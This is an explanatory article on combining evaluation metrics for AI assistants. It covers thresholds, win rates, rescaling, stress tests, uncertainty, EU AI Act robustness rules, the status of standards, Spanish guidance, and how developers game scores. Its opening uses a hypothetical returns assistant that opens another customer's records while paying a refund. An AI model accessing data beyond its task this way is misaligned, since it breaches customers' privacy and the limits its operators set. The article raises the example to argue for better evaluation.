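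Companies often use minimum thresholds to decide whether a system is fit to release. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends using process metrics as well as outcome metrics for these decisions. A returns assistant might pay the right refund but open another customer's records while doing so. That breach would appear in a count of broken rules but not in the assistant's success rate.

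With a minimum of 0.6, a system scoring 0.599 also fails while one scoring 0.601 passes, although no ordinary test could distinguish them. The evaluator then needs a second rule to choose among the systems that pass, such as taking the most accurate.

The safest rule is to remove a system only if another beats it on every metric, but this rarely decides which system to choose. With three unrelated metrics, one of two systems would beat the other on all of them a quarter of the time. With twelve, as in the Princeton study of agents, that would happen about once in 2,000 comparisons. Real metrics tend to rise together, so it happens more often than that in practice.

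### How other systems change a win rate

Suppose we add two more assistants, C and D. Both score higher than A and B on accuracy and flexibility, and between A and B on robustness. Each assistant is then compared with three others on three metrics, which makes nine comparisons per assistant.

| | Accuracy | Robustness | Flexibility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 2 of 9 |
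| Assistant B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 3 of 9 |
| Assistant C | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 8 of 9 |
| Assistant D | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 5 of 9 |

A beats only B on accuracy and flexibility and beats none of its rivals on robustness, so it has two wins. B comes last on accuracy and flexibility but beats all three rivals on robustness, so it has three. B therefore now ranks above A, although neither assistant's scores have changed.

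A shop that can afford C can ignore the reversal, because C beats A on every metric. The reversal matters if C and D are too expensive, or if leaderboard readers take B's higher place to mean that B is better than A. It also lets companies influence a ranking, since C and D could be two versions of the same product.

The HELM team summarised its results for language models with win rates of this kind. Win rates can combine accuracy and cost without anyone deciding how many dollars a point of accuracy is worth. But A's lead of 0.02 in flexibility, which may be due to chance, counts as much as its lead of 0.18 in accuracy.

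Combining the rankings differently would not remove the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voting that also applies to metrics. If a rule always produces a consistent overall ranking of three or more options and never contradicts a unanimous result, then either the order of two options can depend on the other options, or a single voter, here a single metric, decides everything. An evaluator who publishes win rates should therefore list the systems compared and avoid comparing win rates calculated from different sets of systems.

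### Scales, weights and double counting

Averages avoid Arrow's problem because they use the size of each score, but they need a common scale. If an evaluator adds cost in dollars to accuracy, switching to cents multiplies the influence of cost by 100.

A common solution is to rescale each metric so that the worst system scores 0 and the best scores 1. With only A and B in the comparison, A scores 1, 0 and 1, and B scores 0, 1 and 0. A's average is then 0.667 and B's is 0.333, and A's small lead in flexibility counts as much as its large lead in accuracy. Adding C and D stretches the scales for accuracy and flexibility, and A's lead over B shrinks from 0.333 to 0.035. Rescaling this way therefore brings back the dependence on other systems that averages were supposed to avoid.

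Fixing the ends of each scale in advance is safer. For reply time, 0 might be a wait so long that customers give up, and 1 a reply so quick that going faster would make no difference. These are judgements, but customers and staff can usefully debate them, unlike an endpoint set by the slowest assistant that someone happened to test.

Double counting can change the result just as easily. If the evaluator adds a second robustness test, with typing errors, on which A and B again score 0.50 and 0.68, the averages of the four metrics are 0.65 for A and 0.69 for B. B now wins because the weight of robustness has risen from a third to half. Averaging the two robustness tests first, then giving each property equal weight, restores the original result.

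Double counting can also happen when one metric partly contains another. For example, a total that includes accuracy on both ordinary and reworded messages gives extra weight to ordinary accuracy.

Latent-variable indices, such as the one Epoch AI publishes, derive each benchmark's weight from the data. This handles overlap between benchmarks better than a plain average, but the weights reflect how well each benchmark separates systems rather than how much its result matters to a buyer. Someone still has to set the buyer's priorities and write them down. Owotogbe and colleagues include this in their requirements for robustness audits, which should document how robustness may conflict with accuracy, cost, fairness and other properties, and how assumptions about these conflicts affect the decision.

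### Keeping stress tests apart from ordinary ones

When a test mixes ordinary messages with deliberately difficult ones, its score depends on the proportion of each. Scoring the two kinds separately lets users combine the results in their own proportions.

On messages with unusual wording, A gets 0.90 × 0.50 = 45% right and B gets 0.72 × 0.68 = 49% right. If f is the share of the shop's messages that are unusual, the expected accuracies are

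A: 0.90 − 0.45f

B: 0.72 − 0.23f.

These are equal when f is about 0.82. A therefore makes fewer mistakes unless more than four-fifths of messages are unusual, even though the geometric mean and the robustness minimum both favoured B. If one message in ten is unusual, a mistake on an unusual message would have to cost about 41 times as much as one on an ordinary message before B became the cheaper choice. (This leaves out rule changes, which A also handles slightly better.)

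A fails the 0.60 minimum because its accuracy falls by half on the unusual messages. But B does only four points better on those messages, and its drop is smaller mostly because it does worse on the ordinary ones. A shop that worries about customers who write in unusual ways should set a minimum for accuracy on their messages. If the shop set that minimum at 60%, for instance, it would reject both assistants.

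None of this is possible with a pooled score. If half the test messages were unusual, A would get 67.5% and B 60.5%, and a shop with a different mix of messages could not use those figures to calculate the scores for its own mix.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a framework for documenting evaluations, gives another reason for separation. People choosing between models need standardised comparisons, while those deciding whether a system is ready to deploy need thorough coverage of rare but serious errors. A good deployment test may therefore contain far more difficult cases than customers would send.

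Evaluators should also report results under deliberate attack separately, even when they combine everything else, because no fixed share f describes a customer who keeps rephrasing a request until it works.

### Allowing for an imperfect proxy

The comparisons so far treat the scores as exact. Suppose instead that each score has a standard error of 0.03 and that the errors are independent. The difference between the two assistants' averages then has a standard error of about 0.024, more than three times A's lead of 0.007. Without other information, the chance that A is really ahead is only about 61%.

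That figure covers only sampling error. The robustness test may also differ from what happens with live customers, and the best way to allow for this is to use results from earlier assistants. Suppose that 0.60 was their average robustness both in the test and in live use, with a standard deviation of 0.125 in each, and that the two correlated at 0.6. The best linear estimate of a new assistant's robustness in live use is then

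0.60 + 0.6 × (test score − 0.60).

This gives 0.54 for A and 0.65 for B. Both estimates are closer to the average than the test scores are, because an extreme score on an imperfect test is partly due to the test's own error. With these estimates in place of the test scores, A's geometric mean is 0.698 and B's is 0.682, so this rule now favours A as well.

The estimates have a typical error of 0.125 × √(1 − 0.6²), or 0.10. If live results follow a bell curve around these estimates, A has about a 27% chance of meeting the robustness minimum of 0.60 in live use and B about a 68% chance. Nearly a third of assistants with B's score would therefore fall short with real customers, even though B appeared to pass in the test and A appeared to fail.

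Most evaluators lack this kind of follow-up data, but they can still try several values for the correlation and report whether the choice changes. Here, B has the higher geometric mean only if the correlation is above about 0.8, so a shop that doubts it is that high should prefer A under this rule. Accuracy and flexibility scores are also imperfect guides to live use, so a full analysis would adjust them in the same way.

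### Minimums in the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives, but it sets no numerical thresholds. High-risk systems include those that employers use to decide promotions, but would not normally include a shop's returns assistant. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

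The article names each property separately, so it reads more like a set of minimums than an average. A provider could hardly argue that excellent accuracy makes up for poor robustness. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Delays in preparing technical standards were one reason for the postponement.

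The standards matter because Article 15 leaves so much unspecified. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, products that follow a standard are presumed to comply with the law once the EU cites that standard in its Official Journal. Most providers could therefore end up using the method or threshold in such a standard, even though following it is voluntary.

For robustness, that standard was going to be prEN 18229-2. In February, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described it as a draft on accuracy and robustness that would soon go to the European Commission, before a public consultation. The drafting committee seems to have divided the work since then. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 under the title "Transparency". DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project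 page from the German standards body, lists 4 August 2026 as the start date of a separate Part 5 on robustness, and DIN gives the same date for a Part 4 on accuracy. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also lists accuracy and robustness as separate requests.

DIN still lists prEN 18229-2 as "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft edition dated January 2027, but its summary describes a standard on transparency. Anyone who looks up prEN 18229-2 for its robustness requirements may therefore get the wrong document.

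In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed up the work and have the standards available by the end of 2026. The robustness standard will miss that target, and as of December 2026 providers have no harmonised standard to use for robustness. Part 1, on logging, has been in consultation since May 2026, and iTeh Standards lists its publication date as 30 May 2027. Part 5 started later and will probably take longer.

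### Spain's guidance

In the meantime, providers can use national guidance, such as the robustness guide from Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025), which is not legally binding. The December 2025 revision still refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness, and AESIA planned to update the guide once the amending law passed.

The guide leaves the metrics and thresholds to the provider, who should choose them to suit the system's purpose and risks. It describes six steps: set the requirements and metrics, plan the experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide. In an example about employee promotions, the design team uses a minimum-threshold rule, with a separate threshold for each of four characteristics, including stability and sensitivity to changes in the input. The example gives no figures for the thresholds.

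Another example is a system that detects false reports, where the worst mistake is to classify a true report as false. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words at random with others from a general Spanish vocabulary, and examines how the system responds. This test takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but the listed steps don't include checking that each report still means the same thing. In a 200-word report, ten random substitutions could easily remove a "not" or a date.

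AESIA also applies thresholds after the initial test. Providers should give the organisations that use a system a way to monitor its robustness, and the system should alert a human operator when results fall below the documented level. If the provider can't restore that level, it has to correct the documentation and notify those organisations. A threshold is more useful when it is checked throughout a system's use rather than only once, particularly if the conditions of use gradually change.

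If providers set their own thresholds, a company can choose one that its system already meets. But a single threshold for both promotion software and medical devices would make little sense. Owotogbe and colleagues call both for standard metrics that allow comparison and for definitions and thresholds that suit each field. The 128 practitioners they surveyed supported both, although nobody has yet tested these requirements in real audits. One compromise would be to standardise the test and its reporting but let the threshold vary, with a written reason for each choice.

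### When developers aim for the score

A published metric also gives developers a target, and the rule for combining metrics affects where they put their effort. Under the equal-weight average, a point of accuracy raises A's score as much as a point of robustness, so A's developer will work on whichever is easier to raise. Under the geometric mean, a point of robustness raises the score 1.8 times as much as a point of accuracy, because A's robustness is so much lower than its accuracy. A minimum of 0.60 gives the developer a strong reason to reach 0.60 and little reason to go further.

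Some of that effort may raise the score without improving the property it is meant to measure, as with image classifiers trained on a test's own corruptions. Training A on thousands of reworded messages might raise its robustness score from 0.50 to 0.65 but leave it just as easily confused by typing errors.

Scores can also rise without any special training. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of an assistant, all with a true score of 0.60, and tests each with a standard error of 0.03. The best of the 20 will score about 0.66 on average, through luck alone. If the developer publishes that result, buyers will expect an improvement that doesn't exist. On a new set of test messages, the same version would score 0.60 on average.

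The last step of AESIA's method carries a similar risk. If robustness is insufficient, the provider may change the metrics, the experiments or the analysis as well as the system, and should repeat the process until it reaches its goal. A system with a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. AESIA asks providers to record their experiments, and in its promotions example the provider keeps the results of every round. An auditor could therefore see how many attempts the provider made and ask for a final test on new data, with the metrics and threshold already fixed.

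Bordes and colleagues describe two common protections. Hidden test sets prevent developers from optimising for the exact questions, but make results harder for outsiders to reproduce. Regularly replacing the questions also prevents overfitting, but makes scores from different years harder to compare. Both methods would expose a version of an assistant that scored well by luck, but not one trained only on rewording. As with the grid games, detecting the latter takes a different kind of test, which the evaluator could keep unpublished.

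The follow-up data also go out of date. The correlation of 0.6 in the earlier example came from assistants whose developers were not yet aiming for the test. Once buyers start using the score, developers have a reason to raise it by any means, and its correlation with live results may fall. An evaluator who kept using 0.6 would then be too confident in the newest assistants, so evaluators need to repeat the comparison with live results after the metric becomes a target.
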